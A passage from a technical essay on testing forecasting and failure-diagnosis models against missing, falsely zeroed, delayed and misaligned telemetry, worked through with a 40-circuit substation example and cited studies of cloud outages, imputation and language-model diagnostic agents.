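The two-state model of bursts places them at random times, regardless of the load on the circuit. That is often good enough for simulating interference, but less often for simulating missing readings, because the conditions that strain a system also tend to stop its sensors from reporting. A test that removes readings at random times may keep those from the hours that would be missing in practice.

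### Three kinds of missingness

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data by what the probability of a gap depends on:

| Kind | The chance of a gap depends on | Example at the substation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | none of the data | A batch of modems has a bad solder joint, and one fails now and then at any load. |
| Missing at random | only data that did arrive | Radio cabinets overheat on hot days, and a weather station records the temperature. Among equally hot hours, high loads go missing no more often than low ones. |
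| Missing not at random | the missing values themselves | An overload trips a circuit, and the meter, which draws its power from that circuit, goes silent. |

The term "missing at random" is misleading, since gaps that cluster on hot days are hardly random in the everyday sense. But a tester can reproduce them from the temperature record without knowing the missing loads. In the second and third examples, the chance of a gap depends on the state of the system, so the missingness is informative.

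Suppose a circuit carries 1 MW for 90 percent of the time and 2 MW for the rest, an average of 1.10 MW. Its meter loses 2 percent of the readings at 1 MW and half of those at 2 MW, so 6.8 percent of all readings are missing. The remaining readings average 1.05 MW, and the share taken at 2 MW falls from 10 to 5.4 percent. A test that removed 6.8 percent of readings at random would keep the average near 1.10 MW and the share near 10 percent, so the model would get nearly twice as many 2 MW readings in the test as in live use.

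If temperature explains why load readings are lost, the tester can correct for the losses by comparing hours with the same temperature. If the loss depends on the missing load itself, this correction doesn't work, and the tester can't tell from the surviving readings which case applies. Some meters store readings in their own memory and deliver them once the link recovers, so the tester can check by comparing these recovered loads with loads that arrived on time at the same temperature. Deleting every incomplete window before scoring causes a similar distortion, because the score then covers mainly the calm hours.

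### Why monitoring fails during incidents

Monitoring equipment usually shares power, networks and processors with the system it monitors. *ARMOR* (Qian, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how cloud services can lose telemetry as a result. The program that collects a server's metrics can run out of memory and crash. When traffic surges, operations staff often collect fewer traces to save bandwidth for customers' transactions. Heavy traffic and scarce memory also tend to precede failures, so telemetry often disappears during the incidents that engineers most need to diagnose.

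Monitoring can also make an incident worse. Cloudflare (2025), a company that delivers and protects web traffic, reports that during its outage of 18 November 2025 its debugging and monitoring systems used so much processor time that responses to users slowed.

A gap in telemetry can be evidence of an incident. Suppose incidents take up 0.5 percent of all minutes, and a stream of metrics is missing in 1 percent of normal minutes and 30 percent of incident minutes. Then about 13 percent of the missing minutes fall within an incident. If a tester places the same number of missing minutes at random, only about 0.5 percent of them fall within an incident.

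A model can learn to use missing readings as a signal, but the link may not last. If a substation's radio cabinets overheat and stop transmitting on hot afternoons, a forecasting model may learn that missing readings mean high load. Once the owner installs better fans, the remaining gaps will no longer indicate high load. A tester can check whether the model has learned this link by removing a few circuits' readings on cool days with low load and seeing whether the forecast rises.

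### Two states that give the same input

In a partial-service state, part of the infrastructure or part of its monitoring is out of service while the rest runs. These two kinds of outage can look identical in the recorded data. Suppose the substation's 40 circuits carry equal shares of 57.5 MW, or 1.4375 MW each. If four meters fail and the database writes zeros for them, the recorded total falls to 51.75 MW, below the control room's 57 MW warning level, although the true total is still 57.5 MW. If crews had instead switched off those four circuits, their meters would correctly read zero and 51.75 MW would be the true total.

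A model that receives only the 40 load readings gets the same input in both cases. If the load will stay steady for the next hour, then for any forecast ŷ:

|ŷ − 57.5| + |ŷ − 51.75| ≥ 5.75

If the two states are equally common, the average error is at least 2.875 MW, half of 5.75 MW. If one state makes up a share q of these cases, the average error is at least 5.75 MW times the smaller of q and 1 − q. To keep the average below the 1 MW in the substation's contract, the rarer state would have to make up less than 17.4 percent of cases. Even then, the model could stay below 1 MW only by always assuming the more common state, and it would be wrong by 5.75 MW whenever the other occurred.

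The remedy is more information. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failures of AI agents from their logs, makes the general point that whether telemetry is sufficient depends on the task. The 40 readings are enough to estimate the load on the other 36 circuits, but not the total. Four further signals help:

| Signal | Four meters fail | Four circuits are off | The circuits trip and their meters lose power |
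| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Communication flag | lost | good | lost |
| Time of latest reading | stops advancing | keeps advancing | stops advancing |
| Breaker position | closed | open | open, or a stale "closed" |
| Transformer meter | 57.5 MW | 51.75 MW | 51.75 MW |

DNP3, a protocol that many utilities use to collect substation data, can attach a lost-communication flag to each value. The flag distinguishes the first state from the second but not from the third. The breaker position distinguishes the first from the third, but only if it arrives over a link that is still working. The transformer meter is the most useful of the four because it measures the quantity in dispute.

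None of this helps if the archive stores the value but drops the flag, which is easy to overlook. The tester should unplug a spare meter, or simulate its failure, and check that the flag reaches the model's input.

The test should include both states, with a target of 57.5 MW when the meters have failed and 51.75 MW when the circuits are switched off. A rule that added back 10 percent of the load whenever it found four zeros would be correct for the failed meters but 5.75 MW too high for the switched-off circuits.

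### Filling the gap

Most models need a number for every input, so software has to fill in missing readings. Suppose the readings from the four circuits stopped at 3 p.m., when the circuits together carried 5.15 MW. It is now 4 p.m., and the circuits carry 5.75 MW if they are still on. They carried 5.30 MW at this time yesterday, and the readings will show 6.05 MW when they return at 5 p.m.

| Method | Value filled in | Error in the total if the meters failed | Error if the circuits are off |
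| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 MW | −5.75 MW | 0 |
| Last value | 5.15 MW | −0.60 MW | +5.15 MW |
| Same time yesterday | 5.30 MW | −0.45 MW | +5.30 MW |
| Interpolation | 5.60 MW | −0.15 MW | +5.60 MW |
| Scaling up from the other 36 circuits | 5.75 MW | 0 | +5.75 MW |

Every method that works well for filling in readings from failed meters is wrong by more than 5 MW for circuits that are off, so the software has to identify whether the meter has failed or the circuit is off before it fills in any values.

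Interpolation looks good here, but it uses the 5 p.m. reading, which doesn't exist yet at 4 p.m. Filling the gaps in a whole record before replaying it therefore leaks future data, as smoothing does.

The last row is a crude form of learned imputation, in which a model estimates missing values from other times or channels. *Are Time-Indexed Foundation Models the Future of Time Series Imputation?* (Le Naour, Nabil and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on 33 datasets of energy, climate, traffic and other data. Straight-line interpolation had an average error of 0.506 standard deviations of the series. SAITS, a neural network trained on each dataset, had an error of 0.386, and TabPFN-TS, a pretrained model used without further training, had an error of 0.293. But two other networks trained on each dataset, CSDI and TimesNet, had errors of about 0.67. Learned imputation can therefore be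 less accurate than straight-line interpolation, so it is worth testing separately before another model uses its output. The methods also had data from both sides of each gap. In live use, the data after the gap isn't available yet, so errors would probably be higher.

An explicit mask is a second set of model inputs that records which readings arrived. The substation's forecaster would receive 40 loads and 40 markers for each minute. A marker of 1 means the load was measured, even if it is zero, and a marker of 0 means the number is a placeholder.

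Masks fail in two common ways. If the software marks a reading as missing whenever the load is zero, without checking the communication flag, it will mark switched-off circuits as missing too. And if the training data had no gaps, every marker was 1, so the model could not learn what a 0 means. The tester should therefore confirm that the training data contained gaps, with lengths and causes similar to those of real gaps.

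### Cloud services that lose a data type

Qian and colleagues' system, ARMOR, uses a learned version of the mask. It uses metrics, logs and traces to detect failures in cloud services, classify them and identify the faulty component. The researchers designed it for outages in which one of these data types disappears entirely.

Qian and colleagues argue that filling missing metrics with zeros is particularly harmful. Zeros in every channel mean no processor use, no memory use and no traffic, as in a healthy idle service. These healthy-looking values can outweigh real errors in the logs and traces. When they plotted an older model's internal representations, zero filling had moved the failures in among the cases of normal operation. Filling with zeros after standardising the data is no safer, because a zero then stands for the channel's average, which also looks healthy.

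ARMOR processes each data type separately before combining them, so that a gap in one does not distort the others. If a type is missing, the network substitutes a placeholder learned in training and gives it less weight when combining the types. During training, the researchers removed whole data types at random and made the network predict the missing values from the rest.

The researchers tested ARMOR on an online shop with 46 components and a bank's management system with 18, training on the earlier 60 percent of the failures and testing on the rest. They compared it with ART, an earlier system that assumes complete data. To make the comparison fair, they retrained ART with the same random removals of data, tried filling the gaps with zeros, averages and values from similar cases, and reported whichever method did best.

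Losing logs or traces did limited harm, but losing metrics severely reduced ART's accuracy, especially in identifying the faulty component, where ARMOR was more than 60 percent more accurate on both systems. Qian and colleagues attribute this to metrics measuring every resource at every time step, while logs and traces record only separate events, so less information remains without metrics. ARMOR's learned weights fit this explanation, since they were reduced most for missing metrics. ARMOR also performed better when the researchers removed up to 40 percent of the data in smaller pieces, such as single channels or single values.

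That ranking may not carry over to other systems, because it depends on which faults occur. *Robust Failure Diagnosis of Microservice System through Multimodal Data* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) lists the typical symptoms of 1,099 failures that operators injected into a simulated service. The symptoms of 521 failures, all stuck systems or crashed processes, appeared only in the metrics. The symptoms of the other 578, which included failed logins and missing files, appeared in the logs and traces. Losing logs could matter more for a service with many login failures, so results for each type of missing data should also be broken down by type of fault.

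The ARMOR tests have other limits. In one experiment, replacing the learned placeholder with zeros lowered the score for classifying failures from 0.938 to 0.887 on the shop and from 0.869 to 0.771 on the bank. But the unmodified system's scores in that comparison are identical to its scores on complete data, so the experiment appears to measure the lasting effect of training with zeros, not the harm zeros do during an outage. The test sets are also small, with about 84 failures for the shop and 53 for the bank.

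More importantly, the researchers removed data regardless of what the system was doing, although they describe real outages in which data went missing during incidents. Keeping everything else constant is a sensible way to isolate the effect of losing one type of data. A test for deployment also needs gaps that start when they would in practice, such as when memory runs short.

### False zeros from a failed terminal

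Sometimes the equipment itself sends a zero, leaving no gap for software to fill. A remote terminal unit collects the readings at a substation and passes them to the control room. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* simulates failures of these units by setting every reading associated with 15 percent of a grid's buses to zero. Each false zero gives the state estimator a wrong equation, where a missing reading would have left it with one fewer.

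The study also includes a test with missing data, which keeps 80 percent of the voltage readings and some of the line power flows, at most about 30 percent of all readings. The two networks compared below are the study's own, which solves the grid's equations inside one of its layers, and a convolutional network that is only penalised during training for violating them. The numbers are mean squared errors against the true state, so lower is better.

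| Grid and network | All readings | At most 30% of readings | False zeros at 15% of buses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33 buses, equations in a layer | 0.002 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| 33 buses, convolutional | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| 300 buses, equations in a layer | 0.126 | 0.283 | 0.327 |
| 300 buses, convolutional | 0.049 | 0.021 | 0.048 |
| 1,354 buses, equations in a layer | 0.193 | 0.464 | 0.444 |
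| 1,354 buses, convolutional | 0.585 | 0.039 | 0.086 |

False zeros at 15 percent of the buses harmed the network with the equations in a layer about as much as losing at least 70 percent of the readings. A test that imitated failed terminals by deleting their readings would therefore be much too easy for this network.

The convolutional network's results are stranger, because its error on the largest grid fell by 93 percent when most of the readings were missing. Losing readings doesn't normally improve an estimate, so training on the complete data probably went badly. The study attributes a similar pattern in another of its measures to overfitting to noise.

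The study relies on that other measure, how closely the estimate fits the readings, to conclude that its own network is better overall. On the 300-bus grid, however, the convolutional network was closer to the true state in all three tests. Agreement with the readings is a poor guide when some of them are false, so a simulated test should score estimates against the true state, which is available in simulation.

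A false zero is easier to catch in some channels than in others. A live bus has a voltage near its rated value, so a simple limit will reject a zero. A circuit's load really can be zero, so the software needs the flags to tell a false zero from a true one. DNP3 also has a flag for values that a device has not updated since it restarted, which is a likely time for false zeros.

### Scattered gaps and long gaps

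In a recent experiment, hiding scattered points in a series' history harmed forecasts more than hiding the same number of points in contiguous blocks. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained forecasting models on 12 forecasting tasks, with between 10 and 75 percent of each series' history hidden in one of these two ways. Each cell of the table gives the ratio of the resulting forecast error to the error with the full history, first for scattered points and then for blocks.

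| History missing | t0-alpha | Chronos-2 | TiRex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.12 / 1.03 | 1.07 / 1.03 | 1.11 / 1.02 |
| 25% | 1.18 / 1.15 | 1.11 / 1.06 | 1.22 / 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.31 / 1.28 | 1.18 / 1.11 | 1.32 / 1.17 |
| 75% | 1.56 / 1.42 | 1.27 / 1.22 | 1.50 / 1.36 |

Scattered gaps worsened results more than a single block of missing values did, for every model and at every rate of missing data, which surprised the researchers. They attribute this to the models reading a series in patches of consecutive values, 32 at a time in t0-alpha. If 10 percent of points are missing at random, only about 3 percent of patches (0.9³²) are expected to be complete. A single block with the same number of missing points leaves about 90 percent complete. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly by varying the patch length.

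Chronos-2 lost the least accuracy, partly because it forecast the series in each dataset jointly and could use one to make up for gaps in another. An outage that stops all telemetry from a site would remove that advantage.

Blocks of missing data can still be worse than scattered gaps, depending on the task. Le Naour and colleagues measured errors at the missing points themselves and found that they were much larger for blocks. In four weeks of French electricity use, TabPFN-TS had an error of 0.037 standard deviations when half the readings were missing at random, but 0.146 when two whole days were missing, only 7 percent of the data. For French wind power, the errors were 0.098 and 0.470. Scattered gaps have readings within a few minutes or hours of them, which the middle of a missing day lacks.

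Wind-speed data reduced the second wind error to 0.275, so a related channel can partly replace the missing one. But the weather record in that test was complete, and a regional outage might also interrupt data from the weather station.

The position of a block of missing readings also matters. In another experiment, Meyer and colleagues tested t0-alpha on long forecasts. When it received new readings every 32 steps, its error was 0.54 times as large as when it received them every 1,024 steps. The models evidently depend on recent data, which a block covering the latest readings removes.

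The substation's forecaster is probably more exposed, since its input covers only 60 minutes. If half its readings are missing at random, it will almost certainly still have a reading from the last ten minutes. But if the latest 30 minutes are missing and the evening load is climbing by 3 MW an hour, its newest reading is 1.5 MW below the current load. A test should place gaps of the same length at the start, middle and end of the input window, and report the error for each position separately.

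### A model that received good and bad files in turn

A system can also only partly work because engineers are halfway through changing it. Cloudflare's outage began this way. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each web request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query generated a file listing the model's features, and the company sent the file to machines across its network.

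At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers began changing the permissions on the database, one part at a time. When the query ran on an updated part, it returned duplicate rows and produced a bad file, but it still produced a good file when it ran elsewhere. The bad file exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, although the model normally used only about 60.

From 11:28 the network failed, recovered and failed again, depending on whether the latest file was good or bad. Cloudflare says this pattern initially led its engineers to suspect an attack. Once every part of the database had the update, every file was bad. The engineers restored most traffic at 14:30 by inserting an older file by hand.

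When Cloudflare's traffic software failed, the newer version returned errors, while the older one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers with rules to block bots would therefore have blocked many real visitors. In ARMOR's case, zeros instead made a failing service look healthy, so the tester has to find out how the next component treats a default value.

The company's email security system also lost access to one source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. It kept processing mail, but with less accurate spam detection. A test that checks only whether a service is running would not reveal this failure.

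Half-finished updates are hard to test because a single check can easily pass even when the update is faulty. If one fifth of a database has an update that produces bad files, and each query runs on a random part of the database, the chance that n files in a row are all good is 0.8ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 percent only after 14 files, which take 70 minutes to produce at one every five minutes. It is quicker to build one input from the old part and one from the updated part, and feed them to the model in turn. The tester can then check that the software rejects a file with duplicate or missing features, keeps the last valid file and raises an alarm.

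### Language-model agents with missing evidence

Language-model agents can now diagnose outages by querying telemetry themselves. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested various agents on 90 failures from eight public collections. Simple setups, which left the choice of analysis to the model, named a correct root cause first in 65 to 77 percent of cases. Agents with more prescribed procedures did so in 16 to 53 percent. One of these agents could choose only among built-in procedures, so when the matching procedure had no step for logs, it diagnosed the failure without reading them, as if they were missing.

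The researchers excluded cases with incomplete data, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the agents handle missing telemetry. The cases still differed in which types of data their sources had recorded. One agent solved 95.6 percent of the ten cases that had only metrics, while the 17 cases with metrics, logs, traces and events were the hardest for the simple setups. The cases came from different systems with different faults, so this difference doesn't show that less data helps.

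A proper comparison uses the same failures with different amounts of data removed. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) does this with three levels of evidence: logs alone, logs with events, and everything, including metrics and the current state of the system. It checks both whether the diagnosis is right and whether the proposed repair is valid. A baseline method called NB proposed valid repairs in 46.0 percent of cases with full evidence and 6.6 percent with logs alone. Language models' gains from fuller evidence varied by model. With full evidence, one language-model method, LogPrompt, identified the faulty service in over 55 percent of cases but proposed a valid repair in only about 12 percent, so testing the diagnosis alone would have greatly overstated its usefulness.

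*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) found that agents also sometimes treated missing logs from a failed component as a lack of evidence, when the missing logs were a symptom of the failure. In one of Bi and colleagues' cases, a shopping-cart service had logged 3,205 successful stock checks before the incident and none during it. An agent that only searches for error messages would miss this, but a table of log counts before and during the incident makes it obvious.

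A count of zero is ambiguous in the same way as a load of zero, because the program that collects the logs may have crashed. The same service logged 609 refused connections during the incident, so its logs were still arriving and the count really was zero. A good test includes one version of the incident with those error messages and another in which the collector has crashed and no logs arrive. In the second version, the agent should report that the logs are unavailable and look for evidence elsewhere.

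### A test matrix that ends with recovery

The tests can start with a single sensor and widen from there. At the substation, the matrix might look like this:

| What is missing | How to reproduce it | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | silence one circuit for 70 minutes, then repeat with the circuit really off | the forecast changes only in the second case |
| One site | silence all 40 circuits for eight hours | the forecaster stops or marks its output as unreliable |
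| One data type | remove all breaker positions but keep the loads | the software still separates failed meters from circuits that are off |
| One region | silence the neighbouring substations and the weather station too | gap filling does not rely on sources that are also missing |
| Nothing, after an outage | restore the link and deliver the stored readings | how long the error takes to return to normal |

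The regional test should group substations by the communication network they share rather than by location. Substations 50 kilometres apart may share a radio mast, while neighbouring ones may use different telecom companies. The tester can list the communication links and power supplies that each fill-in source, such as a nearby substation, shares with the channel it replaces.

Many tests stop when the readings return, although recovery can cause its own errors. After an eight-hour outage, the substation's 40 meters have 19,200 stored readings to send, a process called backfilling. If the link carries 400 readings a minute and 40 new ones arrive each minute, the backlog takes about 53 minutes to clear. If the meters send the oldest readings first, the forecaster works with old data for most of that time, even though every status light is green. Sending new readings first avoids this, but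 then the forecaster's input window contains current readings alongside a gap that fills slowly.

Cloudflare had a comparable problem after its engineers restored the right file. A backlog of customers' login attempts and retries overwhelmed its control panel, which was less available from 14:40 to 15:30.

Backfilling also removes the eight-hour gap from the archive. To replay the outage and recovery as they happened, the tester therefore needs each reading's arrival time as well as its measurement time. The tester can then check that readings of an overload from six hours earlier do not set off a new warning when they arrive.

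## Testing late, misaligned and out-of-order data

An archive hides ordinary delays as well as outages. A reading that arrives 15 minutes late is missing when the forecaster runs, but a tester who opens the archive a month later will find it in place. A reading that arrives too late for a scheduled state estimate is as useless to that estimate as one that never arrives, and Rytir and colleagues count both as network error.

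### Four times for one reading

| Time | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | the meter samples the load | 16:00:00 |
| Stamp | the meter writes a time on the reading | 16:00:02, because its clock is fast |
| Arrival | the reading reaches the forecaster's server | 16:15:00 |
| Use | the forecaster runs with the reading in its input | 16:15:30 |

Delay is the arrival time minus the measurement time (15 minutes in this example), and jitter is how much the delay varies from one reading to the next. Clock offset is the timestamp minus the measurement time (two seconds in this example), and clock drift is the rate at which the offset changes.

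Engineers who process data as it arrives often sort it by "event time", which *Sequences, yet Functions* (2018) defines as the time contained in the data. In practice this is the timestamp, so sorting restores the right order only if the clocks are right. Devices also differ in which moment they timestamp. According to *Process signature-driven high spatio-temporal resolution alignment of multimodal data* (2024), some acquisition units record when they digitized a signal instead of when the sensor picked it up.

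One circuit's log, in order of arrival, might contain several irregularities within a few minutes:

| Stamp | Load | Arrived | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15:57 | 1.42 MW | 15:57:04 | normal |
| 15:59 | 1.44 MW | 15:59:03 | normal |
| 15:58 | 1.43 MW | 15:59:40 | out of order |
| 15:59 | 1.44 MW | 15:59:41 | duplicate |
| 15:57 | 1.52 MW | 16:20:00 | correction |

The 15:58 reading is out of order because it arrived after one with a later timestamp. A program that adds up readings would count the duplicated reading twice. Deleting readings with repeated timestamps usually solves this. But if the meters record local time, one hour of timestamps repeats on the night the clocks go back, and the software would delete 2,400 genuine readings.

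Unequal reporting rates misalign channels even when every clock is right. If ten meters report 15-minute averages while the load on each rises by 0.01 MW a minute, each average is 0.075 MW below the load at the end of its period, and the sum of the ten averages is 0.75 MW below the total load at that time.

### Why a complete archive makes a test too easy

Ten of the substation's 40 circuits share a radio channel, and one afternoon their readings arrive 15 minutes late. The load on each of the ten is rising by 0.01 MW a minute, while the other 30 are steady. At 16:00 the true total is 57.5 MW and is about to level off, so a forecaster that follows the latest total should forecast 57.5 MW and trigger the 57 MW warning. But its newest readings from the ten circuits are from 15:45, and the total it receives is too low by:

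10 circuits × 15 minutes × 0.01 MW = 1.5 MW

The forecaster predicts 56.0 MW, and the control room gets no warning. If a tester later runs the same forecaster on the archive, the input will add up to 57.5 MW and the test will count a correct warning that nobody received. In this example, any delay of five minutes or more would have prevented the warning.

Late data can also make false changes appear in the record. If crews move 2 MW of load from a circuit whose readings arrive on time to one whose readings arrive 15 minutes late, the recorded total falls by 2 MW for 15 minutes. Published benchmarks usually test other timing faults. Windmann and colleagues, for example, stretch or compress part of the input window, which tests misalignment but not late arrival.

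Epidemic forecasting shows how revised data can distort a test, because hospitals report late and health agencies later revise the figures. An AI system described in *Nature* in 2026 appeared to forecast US hospital admissions for COVID-19 with 11 percent less error than the combined forecast of a public forecasting hub. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that the system had used the final figures, while the hub's forecasters had only the provisional ones. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest data point later changed. Where it changed by at most 1 percent, the system and the hub were equally accurate, but where it changed by more than a quarter, the system's error was 31 percent lower. Nine of the 1,430 cases compared accounted for 20 percent of the total difference in error.

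The system may still be good, since a revised version later competed in real time and ranked first for all three diseases it forecast. The same grouping would help a tester compare a new load forecaster, run on the archive, with the old one's live forecasts. If the new model is better only when many readings arrived late, its advantage probably comes from the archive.

Leaks can also change how models rank. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited a public benchmark in which models predict, for example, how a user's listening will be spread across music genres. The benchmark lets models use past answers as inputs. On three of the four datasets, each answer summarized a single day about five days after its time stamp, but the test program released it right after the time stamp. When the researchers withheld each answer until that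 day ended, the methods that used past answers lost 3 to 17 percent of their score. Their advantage over methods that used only the raw events nearly disappeared on two datasets and reversed on the third.

### Rebuilding what was known at each moment

Economists have long had this problem, because statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) distinguishes a "pseudo-real-time" test, which uses the latest version of the data throughout, from a genuine one, which re-estimates the model at each date from what was available then. For telemetry, a genuine test has five steps:

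1. Log every message when it reaches the model's server. Record the channel, value, stamp, flags and arrival time, using one clock for all arrival times. Add corrections as new rows instead of overwriting old ones.
2. For each forecast, keep only the rows that had arrived when the model started its calculation. If several rows have the same channel and stamp, use the one that arrived last.
3. Run the live software's gap filling and feature calculation on those rows.
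4. Move a simulated clock forward and feed the rows to the software in order of arrival.
5. Score the forecasts against the final, corrected record.

In the log above, a forecast at 16:00 should use 1.42 MW for 15:57, because the correction to 1.52 MW arrived 20 minutes later. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) sets out a similar rule for economic data, in which each value is valid from the date it appears until a new one replaces it. The end date helps select the right row, but the model must never receive it, because it would reveal that a correction was coming.

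Ahmed also proposes running the test again with later corrections included. The difference between the two scores measures how much the leaked corrections affect the model's score.

Training data needs the same reconstruction, so that the forecaster also learns from windows in which data from ten circuits stops 15 minutes early. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes training economic models on early versions of the figures, so that the training data matches what the models will receive in use.

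The live software may also discard late readings that the archive keeps. Many stream processors rely on a watermark, which *One SQL to Rule Them All* (2019) defines as an assertion that all future records will have timestamps later than a given time. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that the common stream processors Spark and Flink ignore events that arrive too late, which makes the result wrong. For an hourly average, a reading is normally too late once the watermark has passed the end of the hour. If the watermark is five minutes behind the clock, the average for 15:00 to 16:00 closes at 16:05. By then, the ten late circuits have delivered readings only up to 15:50, so the average permanently leaves out their last ten minutes. The replay has to apply the same watermark so that it leaves out the same readings.

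Another useful check is to replay an hour of readings in the order they were measured, then again in shuffled order, keeping every delay within the watermark. As *Aion* (2020) explains, processing by event time should give the same result in any order. Forecasts made during the replays may differ, but the features should match once all the readings have arrived.

To verify the replay, the tester needs some of the inputs the model actually received. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes recommendation systems that save every input at the time of prediction and add the correct answer once it is known. This method is reliable but takes a lot of storage. The substation's forecaster uses each reading in 60 successive windows, so saving every window would store each reading 60 times. Saving one window an hour would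 store each reading only once and should still reveal most errors in the reconstruction.

A replay can also hide delays if its timing is too regular. Rajula (2026), in *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag*, compared a simulation with a real data pipeline. One feature was updated every second from data that was already a second old, so its age varied between one and two seconds. The software rejected the feature if it was older than about 1.4 seconds, which happened on 60 percent of requests in the real pipeline. It happened on none in the simulation, where requests also came once a second, always just after an update. Randomizing the request times raised the simulation's rejection rate to 60 percent. The tester should vary the starting time of the substation's forecaster in the replay, unless the forecaster runs at a fixed second of each minute in operation.

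### When nobody stored the arrival times

Many archives store only the time of each measurement, so the tester has to estimate how long the data took to arrive. The database may keep a creation time for each row, which is close to the arrival time unless someone has since reloaded the table. If the operators saved an old model's live forecasts, the tester can rerun that model with various assumed delays and see which delay best reproduces the saved forecasts. Otherwise, the tester can log arrivals for a few weeks, preferably including a storm, and apply the observed delays to the older records.

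A single typical delay is a poor substitute for the observed delays. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023) describes software that looks up the nearest past value while allowing for a source's expected delay, which prevents some leakage. But suppose 95 percent of readings arrive after 20 seconds and 5 percent after 15 minutes. The average delay is 64 seconds, and applying it to every reading in the substation example would make the total only 0.1 MW too low, instead of 1.5 MW. Copying whole episodes of delay from the log is better because it keeps the same circuits late together and at similar loads. A second run with a longer delay will show how much the result depends on the delay estimate.

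Testers also need to check which period each stored average covers. A value stamped 14:00 might cover the 15 minutes before or after 14:00, and the documentation can be wrong, as it was for the benchmark that Wang and colleagues audited. They worked out the true period by comparing each answer with the raw events on different days before and after its stamp. The substation's tester could similarly compare each stored average with the one-minute readings. If the average best matches the readings from 14:00 to 14:15, it could not have existed before 14:15, however fast the link. This method gives only the earliest time the value could have been available, because it cannot detect transmission delays.

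### Clock errors

An arrival log can also expose bad clocks, because:

arrival time − stamp = true delay − clock offset

If a meter's clock is 20 seconds fast and the true delay is five seconds, the reading seems to arrive 15 seconds before it was taken. Rajula's pipeline produced negative ages like this until its three programs shared a starting time. A slow clock is harder to detect because its readings merely look late. Tracking the smallest apparent delay each day helps, because a link's fastest delivery time rarely changes. A sudden change in that minimum suggests that a clock has jumped, and a steady change suggests drift. *Automated detection and localization of measurement and time anomalies* (Kummerow, Ruhe and Roesch, 2025) describes a way to search for such faults with software, using an ensemble of machine-learning models to score SCADA records from several remote terminals for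 wrong values and wrong times.

Clocks can also overflow, a problem that *Securing Time Integrity in Energy IoT Against Clock Drift and Y2K38 Failures* (2026) addresses. A device that counts the seconds since 1970 in a signed 32-bit number will reach its limit on 19 January 2038 and may then jump back to 1901. A tester can set a spare device's clock to the day before and watch what the model receives.

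A few seconds matter little to an hourly load forecast, but a PMU needs far better timing. *An Inspection Game for Monitor Design Against GNSS Timing Attacks* (2026) gives the relation between clock error and angle, which in degrees is:

angle error = 360 × grid frequency × clock error

Moshtagh and colleagues' limit of 0.573 degrees corresponds to a timing error of 0.573 / (360 × 60) seconds, or about 26.5 microseconds, on a 60 Hz grid, and about 31.8 microseconds on a 50 Hz grid. These figures assume that the PMU measures the voltage's magnitude perfectly. The standard's 1 percent limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared magnitude and angle errors, so a magnitude error of 0.6 percent leaves 0.8 percent for the angle, or about 21 microseconds at 60 Hz.

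| Clock error | Angle error at 60 Hz | Angle error at 50 Hz |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 microseconds | 0.03° | 0.03° |
| 13 microseconds | 0.28° | 0.23° |
| 26.5 microseconds | 0.573° | 0.477° |
| 31.8 microseconds | 0.687° | 0.573° |
| 1 millisecond | 21.6° | 18° |

In a simulation in *Supporting Deterministic Traffic on Standard NICs* (2025), irregular time-stamping raised the error of clocks synchronized over a network from 0.03 to 1.5 microseconds, an error that a phasor measurement unit (PMU) could tolerate. PAC World's *Digital Substations IEC 61850 Time Related Issues* reports that a bug in the GPS control system caused a 13-microsecond error in January 2016, about half the PMU limit at 60 Hz. According to the same article, NTP, a common protocol for setting computer clocks, is typically accurate to 1 millisecond. That meets a NERC requirement of 2 milliseconds for recording disturbances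 but is far too inaccurate for measuring phase angles.

Checking the PMU's reported frequency would not reveal a slowly drifting clock. The frequency error equals the grid frequency times the drift, so the earlier example of 0.15 microseconds per second changes a 60 Hz reading by only 0.000009 Hz. Moshtagh and colleagues expressed all angles relative to one reference bus. If that bus's angle comes from a PMU with a bad clock, every other angle will shift, so a test should include a clock error in that PMU.

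*Sparsity-exploiting Gaussian Process for Robust Transient Learning of Power System Dynamics* (Gao, Li and Pileggi, 2025) tests how clock drift affects estimates of generator speed on a simulated 300-bus grid. The researchers used 22 phasor measurement units (PMUs) to infer the speeds of generators that had none. The clocks of five randomly chosen PMUs drifted by 100 milliseconds every second, and a GPS pulse corrected them once a second. The estimate from an ordinary Gaussian process, which predicts unmeasured values from their covariance with measured ones, jumped when the clocks were corrected. The researchers' robust version tolerates large discrepancies in a few covariances and then excludes the PMUs responsible, and its estimate did not jump.

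This drift was about 670,000 times as fast as 0.15 microseconds a second. It would exceed the 26.5-microsecond limit in about a quarter of a millisecond, and by the end of each second it amounted to six full cycles of a 60 Hz wave. A clock that drifted by 0.15 microseconds a second and was corrected every second would never be wrong by more than about 0.003 degrees. The researchers may have needed such a large error because their model follows swings in generator speed that last one to two seconds, and these barely change in a few microseconds.

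The result is therefore evidence that the method can handle badly misaligned data from a minority of PMUs, but not a realistic loss of GPS. The published comparison for clock drift is also a plot without error figures. A more relevant test would remove GPS for several minutes, apply a realistic drift, and use a model that depends on voltage angles. It should also include an error that affects most PMUs at once, as a GPS fault might, because the robust method assumes that only a few are wrong.

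### Waiting, old values and predictions

At 16:00 in the substation example, the newest readings from the ten late circuits are from 15:45. Three simple remedies have different costs:

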